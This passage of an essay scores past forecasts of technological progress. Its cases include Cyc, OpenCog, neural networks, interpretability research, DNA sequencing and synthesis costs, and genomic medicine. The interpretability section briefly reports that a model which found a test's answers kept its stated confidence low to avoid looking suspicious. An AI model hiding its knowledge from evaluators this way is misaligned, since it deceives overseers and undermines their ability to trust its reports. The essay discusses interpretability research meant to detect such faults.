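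The two accounts differ in what should happen next. If AI's help stops growing, the pace should drift back towards the old one while staff and computing power keep growing as before. If each model speeds up the next enough to outweigh diminishing returns, the pace should rise again, to three or four times the old one, even if those inputs grow no faster. METR's current interval is too wide to distinguish 1.5 times the old pace from 2.5 times, so the next assessment will need either a longer record or a much larger change. It would also need to report how fast computing power for experiments grew, because a larger budget could also explain a further acceleration.

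## AI programmes that expected to speed up

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense, meaning the knowledge that writers assume every reader already has, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. He expected from the start that progress would compound. People would enter this knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to learn by reading, after which it would need them less and less. Almost forty years later, people were still checking every entry by hand.

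### Why Cyc was supposed to get faster

Lenat had already seen two of his programs stall. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running before it too stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that the programs contained too little knowledge about the world to produce new ideas by analogy.

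Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained why adding knowledge should become easier as a knowledge base grows. Builders often copy an existing entry and change whatever differs. When the base holds only a couple of hundred entries, there may be nothing similar to copy, but a larger base offers closer matches. Someone entering an article on panthers could copy most of it from the article on lions.

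Later, Cyc would do some of this itself. If its knowledge base included the analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and had a military rule about infiltrators but no medical counterpart, Cyc could suggest the missing rule and make most of the substitutions.

The team planned to start with 400 encyclopedia articles, as different from one another as possible, and to add whatever a reader must know to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add about 30,000 more articles by copying and editing. The team estimated one person-day per paragraph and 150 person-years in all, which is roughly what 30,000 one-paragraph articles would take at that rate. The team therefore seems to have assumed hardly any speed-up in its timetable.

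The early evidence was mixed. Once the team had described irrigation and moved most of that description up to the general concept of transporting, they added the rain cycle quickly. But a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, required a long list of unstated facts, many about economics and human motives. The analogy-making was still largely a proposal, and Lenat and colleagues admitted that it might not work on a larger scale.

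### The crossover that kept moving

Around 1990, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc held a million assertions (single facts or rules), which they estimated was 0.1% of common sense. They thought Cyc could begin learning by reading once it held between 10% and 50%, and expected it to reach that point by 1995.

This is Kurzweil's argument with a smaller percentage. At a constant pace, a programme that has completed 0.1% in five years needs another 495 years to reach 10%. To reach 10% by 1995, Cyc had to double in size every nine months, and to reach 50% it had to double every seven months. Instead it hardly grew, because the team replaced its logical language and had to enter the knowledge again.

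| Year | Assertions | Person-years so far | Lenat's view of the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | – | It will come by 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | It will come within ten years |
| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | 600 | Cyc will know as much as a person by 2007 |
| 2015 | 15 million | – | Cyc has 95% of the knowledge it needs |
| 2022–23 | 30 million | 2,000 | Cyc still can't read well enough |

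The 1995 totals come from Lenat's progress report *CYC* (1995). The figure of 600 person-years comes from Stanford Magazine, which also gave a cost of $60 million. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the final cost at $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

In 2001, Lenat drew his forecast for Cyc as a graph for a journalist. The line rose gently from 1985 to 2000, then sharply from 2001, when members of the public would start adding knowledge over the internet. It flattened about ten years later, when Cyc would have read everything. The sharp rise was still in the future, so no data supported it. Cycorp, the company Lenat had set up to continue the work, released an online game in 2005 in which players judged whether statements were true, but the game never got beyond a test version.

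The number of assertions in Cyc grew roughly exponentially over the whole period, doubling about every six and a half years. Anyone who took this as an encouraging sign would still have been wrong about when Cyc would learn by reading.

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. If a million assertions were 0.1% of common sense, the crossover required between 100 million and 500 million. In 1991, Lenat put it at about 10 million, and his 2015 figure of 95% implies about 16 million. Cyc thus went from at most 1% of the way to the crossover to 95% while its assertions increased only fifteenfold, so much of the apparent progress came from lowering the estimated threshold. By 2021, Cyc had more than 25 million assertions and still couldn't learn by reading.

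In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what was missing was specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described how a company selling the system added that knowledge by interviewing experts and going through documents. This was a normal way to build a commercial product, but the crossover was supposed to end the need to add knowledge by hand.

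### What the early figures showed

The plan predicted that each person would add more knowledge every year, and outsiders could have checked this. By 1995, 100 person-years had produced a million assertions, or 10,000 per person-year. By 2002, another 500 person-years had added half a million, or 1,000 per person-year. The comparison is rough, because the staff also wrote software and worked for customers, and in the early 1990s they had re-entered knowledge they had already worked out. Even so, output per person-year fell tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that depended on it increasing.

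The cost per assertion eventually fell, by about a factor of seven after 2015. By then, many of the new assertions probably came from customers' written rules, which are easier to encode than common sense.

Lenat was partly right about the mechanism. Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups in which lightly trained analysts could enter up to 100 facts an hour by filling in forms, whereas a rule had once taken about 80 minutes. When Cyc answered questions for a hospital, 95% of the assertions it used had been in the system before the project began. Existing knowledge made similar facts easier to add, but it didn't enable Cyc to translate ordinary English into its own logical language, which the crossover required.

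Lenat had deliberately avoided natural language understanding and automatic machine learning, which he called "free-lunch tactics", because he thought they would need Cyc's knowledge first. The most informative measure would therefore have been the share of sentences in a fresh newspaper that Cyc could absorb each year without help. In 1994, Guha and Lenat said that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of USA Today. In 2006, a Cycorp system for gathering facts from text got about half of its sentences right. The figures are too few and the tests too different to show a trend, but neither result suggests that Cyc was about to read unaided. In Lenat's last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, people still checked each assertion before it went into Cyc.

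Comparing dated predictions would have made a forecaster suspicious by 1995, when the crossover was due and Lenat postponed it by up to ten years. Output per person gave stronger grounds for suspicion by 2002. Fitting a curve to the number of assertions would have given none.

### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation had run into the problem of understanding English a generation before Cyc. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three, as researchers added words and rules. But the team had chosen the sentences to suit the program, so the demonstration was weak evidence of how well it would translate ordinary text. In 1966 a US government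 committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the field lost most of its funding.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained in 1960 why more rules wouldn't be enough. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Grammar can't settle which pen is meant, because both meanings are nouns. The machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel dismissed that idea as hopeless, and Lenat later tried to carry it out.

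The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers solve an easy version of a problem, call it a first step, and infer that more steps of the same kind will lead to the full solution. Calling it a first step assumes that it lies on a path to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. Researchers can measure their progress exactly, and even show that it is speeding up, without learning how far their approach can go.

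Dreyfus had plenty to criticise in the early record of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In 1957, soon after helping to write a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Chess also shows the limits of the argument, because the early programs were on a path to the goal. Like them, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, but on far faster hardware. Simon's method worked, though later than he predicted. Showing that a forecast rests on the fallacy removes the support for it, but isn't evidence that the programme will fail.

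Machine translation eventually succeeded through statistical systems, and later neural networks, that learned from huge collections of text that people had already translated. Systems that first converted each sentence into a universal logical language almost died out after the 1990s. Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the approach of his time but wrong to think that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable.

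The general form of the fallacy applies to every young programme, so it doesn't help tell good ones from bad. Bar-Hillel's version was more useful because it named an obstacle, so anyone could have checked each year whether longer dictionaries and more rules were making programs better at sentences like the one about the pen.

### OpenCog and progress nobody can see

Some researchers think a programme to build a mind may have nothing to show until it is almost finished. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from several kinds of memory and learning that work together. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy". In their simplified example, a mind with all ten of its necessary components reaches human level, one with eight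 is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may hardly do anything.

Goertzel and Wigmore then make the stronger assumption that, for any given task, somebody can build a simpler program that does it better than six of the ten components working together. They think this is plausible because components that must cooperate are harder to build than ones that work alone, which matched their own experience with OpenCog. If so, special-purpose programs will beat a partly built system on every test. They conclude that researchers on such a project needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results.

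If the argument is right, a good project could look like a failure. But a badly designed project would look just as unimpressive, so weak results would not be evidence for or against a project. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing and say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

If the components need one another, as these programmes assume, connecting two of them should sometimes produce more than the two achieve separately, and the gains should grow as the team adds others. A project with eight of its ten components working and no such gains would have evidence against its theory. Outsiders can also check whether the team finishes components when it said it would.

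In the comments on the essay, Josh Jordan proposed using the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text, as a test. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors and a human-like mind could make dramatic ones, but that there might be no feasible steps in between. The test was better than this reply suggested, because language models later filled that gap. They learn to predict text, which is mathematically almost the same task as compressing it, and as they got better at predicting they also got better at many other tasks. Partial progress is therefore visible on at least one route to broad ability, though this doesn't prove that it would be visible on OpenCog's route.

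Another commenter, Russell Wallace, recommended combining many different tests, since a single test is weak evidence of general ability. Goertzel objected that the ranking would depend on how the tests were weighted. This is a problem when comparing two similar systems, but a system that improves on nearly all the tests moves up under any reasonable weighting.

OpenCog's roadmap put "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021. In an online discussion of the roadmap, a developer said that the design needed no major conceptual breakthroughs and was unlikely to take more than about twenty years with adequate funding. By the end of 2021, OpenCog was nowhere near human level, and its developers were rebuilding the system from the ground up under the name Hyperon. A shortage of money may explain some of the delay, but the rebuild is evidence against the claim that the existing design only needed to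 be implemented.

A missed date is evidence against the design, even if nothing before that date is evidence either way. Suppose an outsider in 2011 gave the design a 20% chance of working, and an 80% chance of being finished by 2021 if it did work. The probability that it works but is late is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that it doesn't work is 0.8. If 2021 passes and the design isn't finished, the chance that it works falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%.

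### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks disappointed people for longer than OpenCog did. In 1958, the US Navy presented an early network, the perceptron, as the beginning of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons couldn't compute some basic functions, and interest fell. It revived in the 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with several layers, and then faded again.

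Supporters of neural networks kept saying the networks needed to be bigger. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum mocked this in 1991: "If only our neural nets were big or cerebellar or hyperlinear enough." In 2012, researchers entered a large network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It got 15% of them wrong, against 26% for the best rival, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

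The best-known measure of progress showed little sign of a coming speed-up. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate of the best neural networks halved about every seven years, from roughly 0.9% in 1998 to 0.4% in 2003, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in 2012. A rival method, the support vector machine, reached about 0.6% in the early 2000s, so the results didn't clearly favour neural networks. The test had also become so easy that larger networks had little room to show an advantage.

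The time needed to repeat an old result would have been a more informative measure. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs took three days to train a network to read digits from postal codes. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the work on a laptop in about 90 seconds. This was nearly 3,000 times faster, which means the time had halved about every three years. Most of the gain came from better computers. Researchers in the 2000s could have measured the same trend and asked what networks would do with a thousand times more computation.

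There were also signs that more data and computation would help. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several simple learning programs, including one similar to a perceptron, to choose between easily confused words. Their accuracy was still rising when the training text reached a billion words. In 2009 researchers at Stanford trained some networks up to 70 times faster by using graphics chips. In 2011 a deep network cut the error rate on a speech-recognition test from 27% to 18.5%, and another made about half as many mistakes as people did in a traffic-sign recognition contest.

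A year or two before the ImageNet result, an attentive observer could have expected rapid gains, because the same approach had just improved sharply on several kinds of problem. The experts Hanson asked in 2012 hadn't noticed these gains yet. A confident forecast from 1995 would be much harder to defend, because computers were then too slow to test the idea.

 

Lenat and the supporters of neural networks both said their systems needed to be larger. Outsiders could test the claim about networks on public data, and by 2011 larger networks were winning, but Cycorp never published a comparable series of results for Cyc.

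The feedback test would have misled a forecaster here. A network that read digits didn't help anyone build the next one, but progress still sped up because computation and data were growing for reasons outside the programme. The main ones were video games, which paid for better graphics chips, and the internet, which supplied millions of photographs.

### Interpretability in 2026

Forecasts about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, are still unresolved. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, including tendencies to deceive. Anthropic, which he heads, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

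His optimism rested on a series of discoveries. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to recognisable things, such as cars. Most neurons in language models, however, responded to several unrelated concepts. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features seemed to match one concept each. By 2025, Anthropic was also tracing circuits, groups of features that carry out steps of reasoning, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

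Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the mapping was at most about 3% complete. The largest list in Anthropic's 2023 work on a tiny model had about 131,000 features, so the count doubled roughly once a month between that work and May 2024. At that rate, five more doublings would have brought it to a billion before the end of 2024.

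That calculation is not useful as a forecast, because researchers choose the length of the list before they train the autoencoder. They can produce a longer list by using more computation, without understanding any more of the model.

The features were also less clear than they had seemed. One labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and teams that mapped the same model got different results. Autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give autoencoders lower priority. Researchers have since largely given up on finding a single best technique and use several together.

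One of these is the linear probe, which averages a model's activity over many examples of a concept and then looks for the same pattern elsewhere. Another is the activation verbaliser, an AI system that learns to describe a model's internal activity in English. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test, a verbaliser's description indicated that the model was keeping its stated confidence low to avoid looking suspicious. Amodei's check-up is supposed to catch this kind of fault. But verbalisers also guess when they have little information, and they don't explain how the model works.

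The available methods give different impressions of the field's pace:

- **Expert judgement** is unstable. Researchers were excited in 2023, discouraged by 2025 and more hopeful again in 2026. Amodei's forecast also comes from the head of a company that has invested heavily in the field.
- **Milestone intervals** appear to shrink, from six years of work on image models to several new techniques in 2026 alone. But people drew up the list afterwards, and the field has grown, so there may simply be more people producing techniques.
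- **Repeat costs** would be the best measure of efficiency, but laboratories don't seem to publish them. In 2025, Amodei said researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.
- **Feedback** is present, because AI systems now label features and describe other models' activity. People still have to check whether the descriptions are true, and this could become the slowest step.

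None of this establishes a doubling time. It is consistent with a field that is getting better at finding particular faults, but there is much less evidence that the field is getting closer to fully explaining any large model. These goals may need separate forecasts, because a verbaliser that nobody understands could help Anthropic meet its 2027 goal while adding little to knowledge of how networks reason.

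The models that researchers study are also changing, and Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI systems. Researchers could explain more every year even as the unexplained part of the newest model grew. They could check whether their methods are improving by applying them to the same old model over time, and whether the methods are keeping up by applying them to the newest one.

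Anthropic has run an exercise that could supply both measurements. One team planted a fault in a model, and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Repeating this every year with new hidden faults, and giving only half the teams the tools, would show how many more faults teams find with the tools and how many hours the tools save. The 2027 goal also needs a number, since "most" and "reliably" leave a lot of room for argument about whether Anthropic has met it.

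## Forecasts made from sequencing curves and how they turned out

After the Human Genome Project, DNA sequencing became cheaper so quickly that people began using its cost curve to forecast how many people would have their genomes sequenced, how cheaply laboratories would synthesise DNA and how soon genetics would change medicine. The dates given in several of these forecasts have now passed.

The first curves were based on little evidence. Carlson (2022), a biotechnology analyst, recalls that in 2000 he had to phone laboratories to ask how much time and effort they put into sequencing. When he submitted his results for publication, a reviewer replied that they knew of no data suggesting exponential improvement. The physicist Freeman Dyson was sceptical too. Carlson was right that sequencing was improving exponentially, but the pace of improvement changed twice over the next two decades.

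### The cost of reading a genome

Since 2001, NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. The chapter *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the figures up to May 2022. The figures fall into three periods.

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost per genome at the end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
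| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 34 months |

The steep fall began when the centres switched to a new generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments at once and are included in NHGRI's figures from January 2008. In the third period, much of the fall came in a single quarter of 2015, when a new Illumina system helped cut the cost from $4,211 to $1,363. The cost then took about four and a half years to halve.

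Extending either of the first two trends would have given a poor forecast. At the pace of 2001–2007, the cost of sequencing a genome would have fallen to $1,000 in 2028. At the pace of 2007–2011, it would have reached $1,000 at the end of 2012 and about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. NHGRI's figure first fell below $1,000 in November 2019, so the first forecast would have been about nine years too late and the second seven years too early, though both used the right quantity and several years of good data.

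The steepness of the curve also depends on whether it shows the cost of raw letters or of a whole genome. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of a million raw letters by the size of the genome and by the number of times a machine has to read each part, rather than by adding up the bills for actual genomes. The old machines needed to read each part about six times, but NHGRI assumes 30 readings for the new ones because they produce shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of raw letters fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold.

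NHGRI's figure also leaves out quality checks, the development of new technology and most of the data analysis. In October 2005 the formula gave $13.8 million for a human-sized genome. The dog genome, which is about that size and was published the same year, cost roughly $30 million.

People forecast this curve, or at least set targets for it. In 2004 NHGRI began funding new sequencing technology, aiming for a $100,000 genome within five years and a $1,000 genome within ten. It met the first target on time, as sequencing a genome cost $70,333 in October 2009.

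Whether the second target was met depends on whose cost figures are used. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014. The Scientist's *$1,000 Genome at Last?* breaks that price into $800 for chemicals, $135 for wear on the machine and $65 for overheads such as staff. Buyers had to order at least ten machines, for a total of $10 million or more. NHGRI's own figure that month was $4,008, and it took almost six more years to fall to $1,000. Both targets came with grants to help meet them, so they are better evidence of what a funder can achieve than of how well anyone can extrapolate.

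The figures since 2022 are mainly sellers' prices. Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022 (House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood, *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives*). In October 2025 PacBio, whose machines read much longer fragments, was offering a trial price of about $300 (Albert, 2025, *Everything you need to know from ASHG25*). The cheapest advertised genomes in 2026 cost around $100 or slightly less. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* warns that headline prices can leave out labour, preparation, analysis and data storage, so $100 isn't directly comparable with NHGRI's $562.

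### How many people have been sequenced

There is no official count of people whose genomes have been sequenced, but there are estimates for several dates. Khan's *How many human genomes have been sequenced?* (2011) reported a genomicist's rough figure of 30,000 in November 2011. *Big Data* (Stephens, Lee and colleagues, 2015) put the number at about 250,000 by July 2015, including some still in progress. The Broad Institute, a large American sequencing centre, put it at nearly a million in April 2018, and Illumina's *25 greatest impacts in 25 years* (2023) gave nearly four million for April 2023.

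The number doubled about every 14 months up to 2015, every 16 or 17 months up to 2018, and every two and a half years after that. Only some of these estimates include people who have had just their exome sequenced (the 1–2% of the genome that codes for proteins), but the slowdown is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

Craig Venter, who had founded Celera, forecast five million sequenced genomes by 2020. The trend between the last two estimates puts the number at about two million at the end of 2020 and five million around the beginning of 2024. Venter's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two or three, or about three years too early.

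Stephens and colleagues made a much bolder forecast of 100 million to 2 billion genomes by 2025. Nobody seems to have published a careful count for that year. If the pace of 2018–2023 continued, the total was around nine million. Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *The average individual genome*, say only that "many millions" of people have had an exome or genome sequenced. If the total was roughly ten million, the forecast was 10 times too high at its lower end and 200 times too high at its upper end.

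Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute and his colleagues were more cautious in 2019, when they estimated that over 60 million patients would have their genomes sequenced in health care by 2025 (Nicolaus 2019, *National Genomic Data Initiatives*). The estimate was too high by a factor of at least six.

Birney's figure and the low end of the 2015 range imply almost the same growth rate. Going from 250,000 in 2015 to 100 million in 2025 requires a doubling every 14 months, as does going from roughly 1.5 million in 2019 to 60 million in 2025. The number had grown at the same rate between 2011 and 2015. Stephens and colleagues based their range partly on a comparison with the share of people who use the internet, but their low figure is the same as if they had extended the recent pace for ten more years.

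They also projected the amount of sequence data, a more direct measure of the machines' output. They estimated that the world's machines could produce 35 petabases a year in 2015 (a petabase is 10¹⁵ letters), and considered doubling times of 7, 12 and 18 months. Even doubling every 18 months gives about 3,500 petabases a year by 2025. Illumina has since reported that its machines produced the equivalent of more than ten human genomes a minute in 2025, or about five million a year. At 100 billion raw letters per genome, that is around 500 petabases, about a seventh of the slowest projection. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one company's output against the whole world's capacity, but Illumina makes most of the machines.

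### Why so few people were sequenced

Cost explains part of the shortfall. Stephens and colleagues had written that sequencing hundreds of millions of people would require the price to fall from about $1,000 by at least another factor of 10 to 100. By 2022, NHGRI's figure had fallen by less than a factor of three. At $562 each, sequencing 100 million genomes would cost $56 billion, excluding analysis.

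Public programmes have struggled to pay for much smaller numbers. The American programme All of Us aims to recruit a million people. By the end of June 2026 it had released 535,000 genomes, just as its budget was being cut by 72%, according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026). House and colleagues found that 58 genomic projects had recruited, on average, 54% of their published targets.

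Many projects also don't need whole genomes. Genotyping, which checks only selected positions, is cheaper and accurate enough to find known variants. Almost half of the 257 projects in House and colleagues' database use it. Including genotyping makes the totals far larger, which matters for scoring the forecasts. IQVIA, the health-data company that keeps the database, estimated that researchers had analysed 38 million genomes by any method at the start of 2020, and forecast 52 million by 2025. The 69 projects that reported their size in both years grew by 14.6 million people, which would bring the total to almost 53 million. New projects would add to that, though some people take part in more than one. The forecast, which assumed growth of only 6 or 7% a year, seems to have been about right, though IQVIA also collected the figures that confirm it.

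It is harder to say how much consent mattered, because House and colleagues found that most projects publish little about how they obtain it. Storage was the main worry in 2015, but it was never really tested because far less data arrived than expected.

### The cost of writing DNA

In June 2016, 25 scientists proposed a successor to the Human Genome Project that would build genomes instead of reading them. *The Genome Project–Write* (Boeke et al., 2016) set the goal of cutting the cost of engineering and testing large genomes in cells more than 1,000-fold within ten years. The group expected the project to make prices fall sharply, as the Human Genome Project had done for sequencing. Carlson, one of the 25, had been tracking the cost of both reading and writing DNA.

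The table compares the costs of reading and writing a million letters of DNA. The reading costs are NHGRI's cost per genome divided by 3,000, and the writing costs up to 2017 are Carlson's prices for synthetic genes. Carlson also lists reading costs, but they fall a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, which looks like an error, and he recommends NHGRI's figures.

| Year | Reading a million letters | Writing a million letters |
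|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $13,400 | $4,000,000 |
| 2006 | $3,500 | $1,000,000 |
| 2009 | $23 | $390,000 |
| 2012 | $2.20 | $200,000 |
| 2017 | $0.34 | $20,000 |
| Latest | $0.19 (2022) | $70,000–150,000 (2026) |

Between 2003 and 2017, reading DNA became about 40,000 times cheaper and writing it 200 times cheaper. The price of writing halved about every 22 months, a pace that would have made it about 44 times cheaper between 2016 and 2026. The project's goal of making it 1,000 times cheaper over that decade required the price to halve every year, almost twice as fast.

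Instead, the price of gene synthesis stopped falling. Carlson put it at 3 cents a letter in 2016 and 2 cents in 2017. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives 4 cents for 2023. In January 2026 Elegen, a DNA supplier, announced major price cuts that brought its lowest list price to 7 cents. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found four suppliers advertising between 7 and 15 cents that August. Large customers may pay less than the advertised price, and suppliers differ in the length and accuracy of the DNA they sell, so the apparent rise may not be real. But these figures show no large fall, let alone a thousandfold one.

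Suppliers assemble genes from short strands of DNA, which used to cost about 5 cents a letter. They can now make these strands in tiny volumes on chips for between 0.001 and 0.1 cents a letter, according to Carlson's 2025 update. A forecaster using this measure could claim that the cost of writing DNA had fallen by a factor of between 50 and 5,000, but the measure is not what a laboratory pays for a finished gene.

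The price of letters also covers only part of the project's goal, which included reducing the cost of assembling the DNA, putting it into cells and testing the result. The proposal said that building a human genome at 2016 prices would cost more than the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion. At Carlson's price for that year, three billion letters would have cost $90 million. Unless the project's founders used a much higher price, most of the cost must have been in the other steps, and nobody seems to have tracked those costs over time.

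The project hardly started. In *Why a Synthetic Human Genome is Still Worth Building*, Pinglay (2026), who recalls being smuggled into an early meeting as a first-year graduate student, writes that the technology wasn't ready and the money didn't come, so the project remained a series of meetings and pilot proposals. The founders had hoped for $100 million in commitments in the first year. The forecast of a price drop was conditional on the project going ahead, so we can infer little from its failure about what $100 million might have achieved, though it does show that the price wasn't going to fall by itself.

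A 2019 roadmap for the field, described by the trade publication GEN, aimed to cut the cost of writing a human genome to $1,000 within ten years. At 7 cents a letter, the DNA alone would now cost $210 million. The Synthetic Human Genome Project, which began in Britain in 2025 with £10 million from Wellcome, aims to build a single human chromosome in the next five to ten years, which is closer to what laboratories have managed so far. The yeast genome has about 12 million letters, and Molloy (2025) reports in *Hitchhiker's guide to building life from the genome up* that the first synthetic version took ten years.

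### Maps of the brain

In the 2010 open letter defending his genome argument, Kurzweil extended the sequencing comparison to the brain, forecasting that people would understand its basic principles of operation within two decades. This forecast isn't due until about 2030, and it will be hard to score even then, because he didn't set a test for what counts as a basic principle.

In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project, which had begun nine years earlier, published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about half a billion connections. That volume is roughly 0.2% of the whole brain. On a linear forecast, mapping the rest would take about 4,500 years. If the mapped volume doubled every year, it would take nine years. Observers of the Human Genome Project faced the same choice between linear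 and exponential forecasts in 1997, but they had more evidence, since MICrONS produced one large map and not a series of yearly totals.

With the methods of the early 2020s, a complete map of a mouse's brain would cost billions of dollars, largely because people have to correct the mistakes software makes in tracing each neuron. E11 Bio, a non-profit, hopes to cut this to about $100 million. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by a larger factor in the four years after 2007, so the goal isn't absurd. But reaching it depends on whether software can take over the corrections, which is unrelated to the cost of sequencing.

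Even a complete map of the brain might not do much to fulfil Kurzweil's forecast. Biologists published the wiring of a small roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't predict everything the worm will do.

### What medicine got from the genome

At the White House announcement of the draft genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins expected genetic diagnosis within ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years after that, and a complete transformation of treatment after another 15 or 20 years.

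Medicine had changed little by the first of these dates. In 2010 Collins himself wrote that the effects on clinical medicine had been modest. That year, researchers who had followed more than 19,000 women for about twelve years reported that a score based on 101 genetic variants didn't improve predictions of heart disease once they accounted for the usual risk factors. Yet the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen about 3,000-fold since 2001.

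The benefits came later and were uneven. According to Illumina, some of the earliest were in prenatal testing and cancer. House and colleagues report that whole-genome sequencing gave a new diagnosis to 25% of participants in research based on England's 100,000 Genomes Project. They also report that drug candidates with support from human genetics are 63% more likely to win approval than those without. Genetics may not be the cause of the higher approval rate, since companies may look for genetic support mostly for diseases they already understand well. Hardly anyone in 2000 was promising that laboratories would track new variants of a virus almost as they appeared, but in December 2021 they were doing so by sequencing 67,000 samples of the Covid-19 virus a day.

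Progress on common diseases has been slower. Wright and colleagues examined nearly a million whole genomes and found that the average person has about 50 rare variants of uncertain significance in genes linked to inherited disease, but only one to three that experts classify as harmful or probably harmful. Most of these don't make the carrier ill, because the person also has a working copy of the gene. A laboratory can read a healthy person's genome for a few hundred dollars and still be unable to tell them what much of it means. In surveys cited by House and colleagues, 98% of doctors thought genetic tests could improve predictions of how patients respond to drugs, but only 10% felt they had the knowledge and resources to use them.

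Collins was broadly right that diagnosis would come first and treatment later. His dates were too early for common diseases and about right for some rare ones. Clinton's forecast can't be shown to be wrong because he gave no date.

### The score

The table runs from the cost of sequencing to medicine, the outcome furthest from it. A miss of "10 times" means the forecast was ten times too high or the cost remained at ten times the target.

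| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Due | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading | $100,000 genome (NHGRI's target) | 2009 | $70,333 | Hit |
| Cost of reading | $1,000 genome (NHGRI's target) | 2014 | $1,000 by Illumina's count, $5,731 by NHGRI's | Hit, or missed by 6 times |
| Genomes analysed by any method | 52 million (IQVIA) | 2025 | About 53 million | Hit |
| People sequenced | 5 million (Venter) | 2020 | About 2 million | Missed by 2–3 times |
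| Patients sequenced | Over 60 million (Birney) | 2025 | At most about 10 million | Missed by at least 6 times |
| People sequenced | 100 million to 2 billion (Stephens and colleagues) | 2025 | About 10 million | Missed by 10–200 times |
| Cost of writing | Over 1,000 times cheaper (Boeke and colleagues) | 2026 | No clear fall in the price of genes | Missed by about 1,000 times |
| Cost of writing | $1,000 written genome (2019 roadmap) | 2029 | About $210 million for the DNA alone | Open, but very far off |
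| Understanding the brain | Basic principles known (Kurzweil) | About 2030 | No agreed test | Open |
| Medicine | Genetic diagnosis, then treatments (Collins) | 2010 and 2015 | Real gains, mostly in rare disease and cancer | Partly right, often late |

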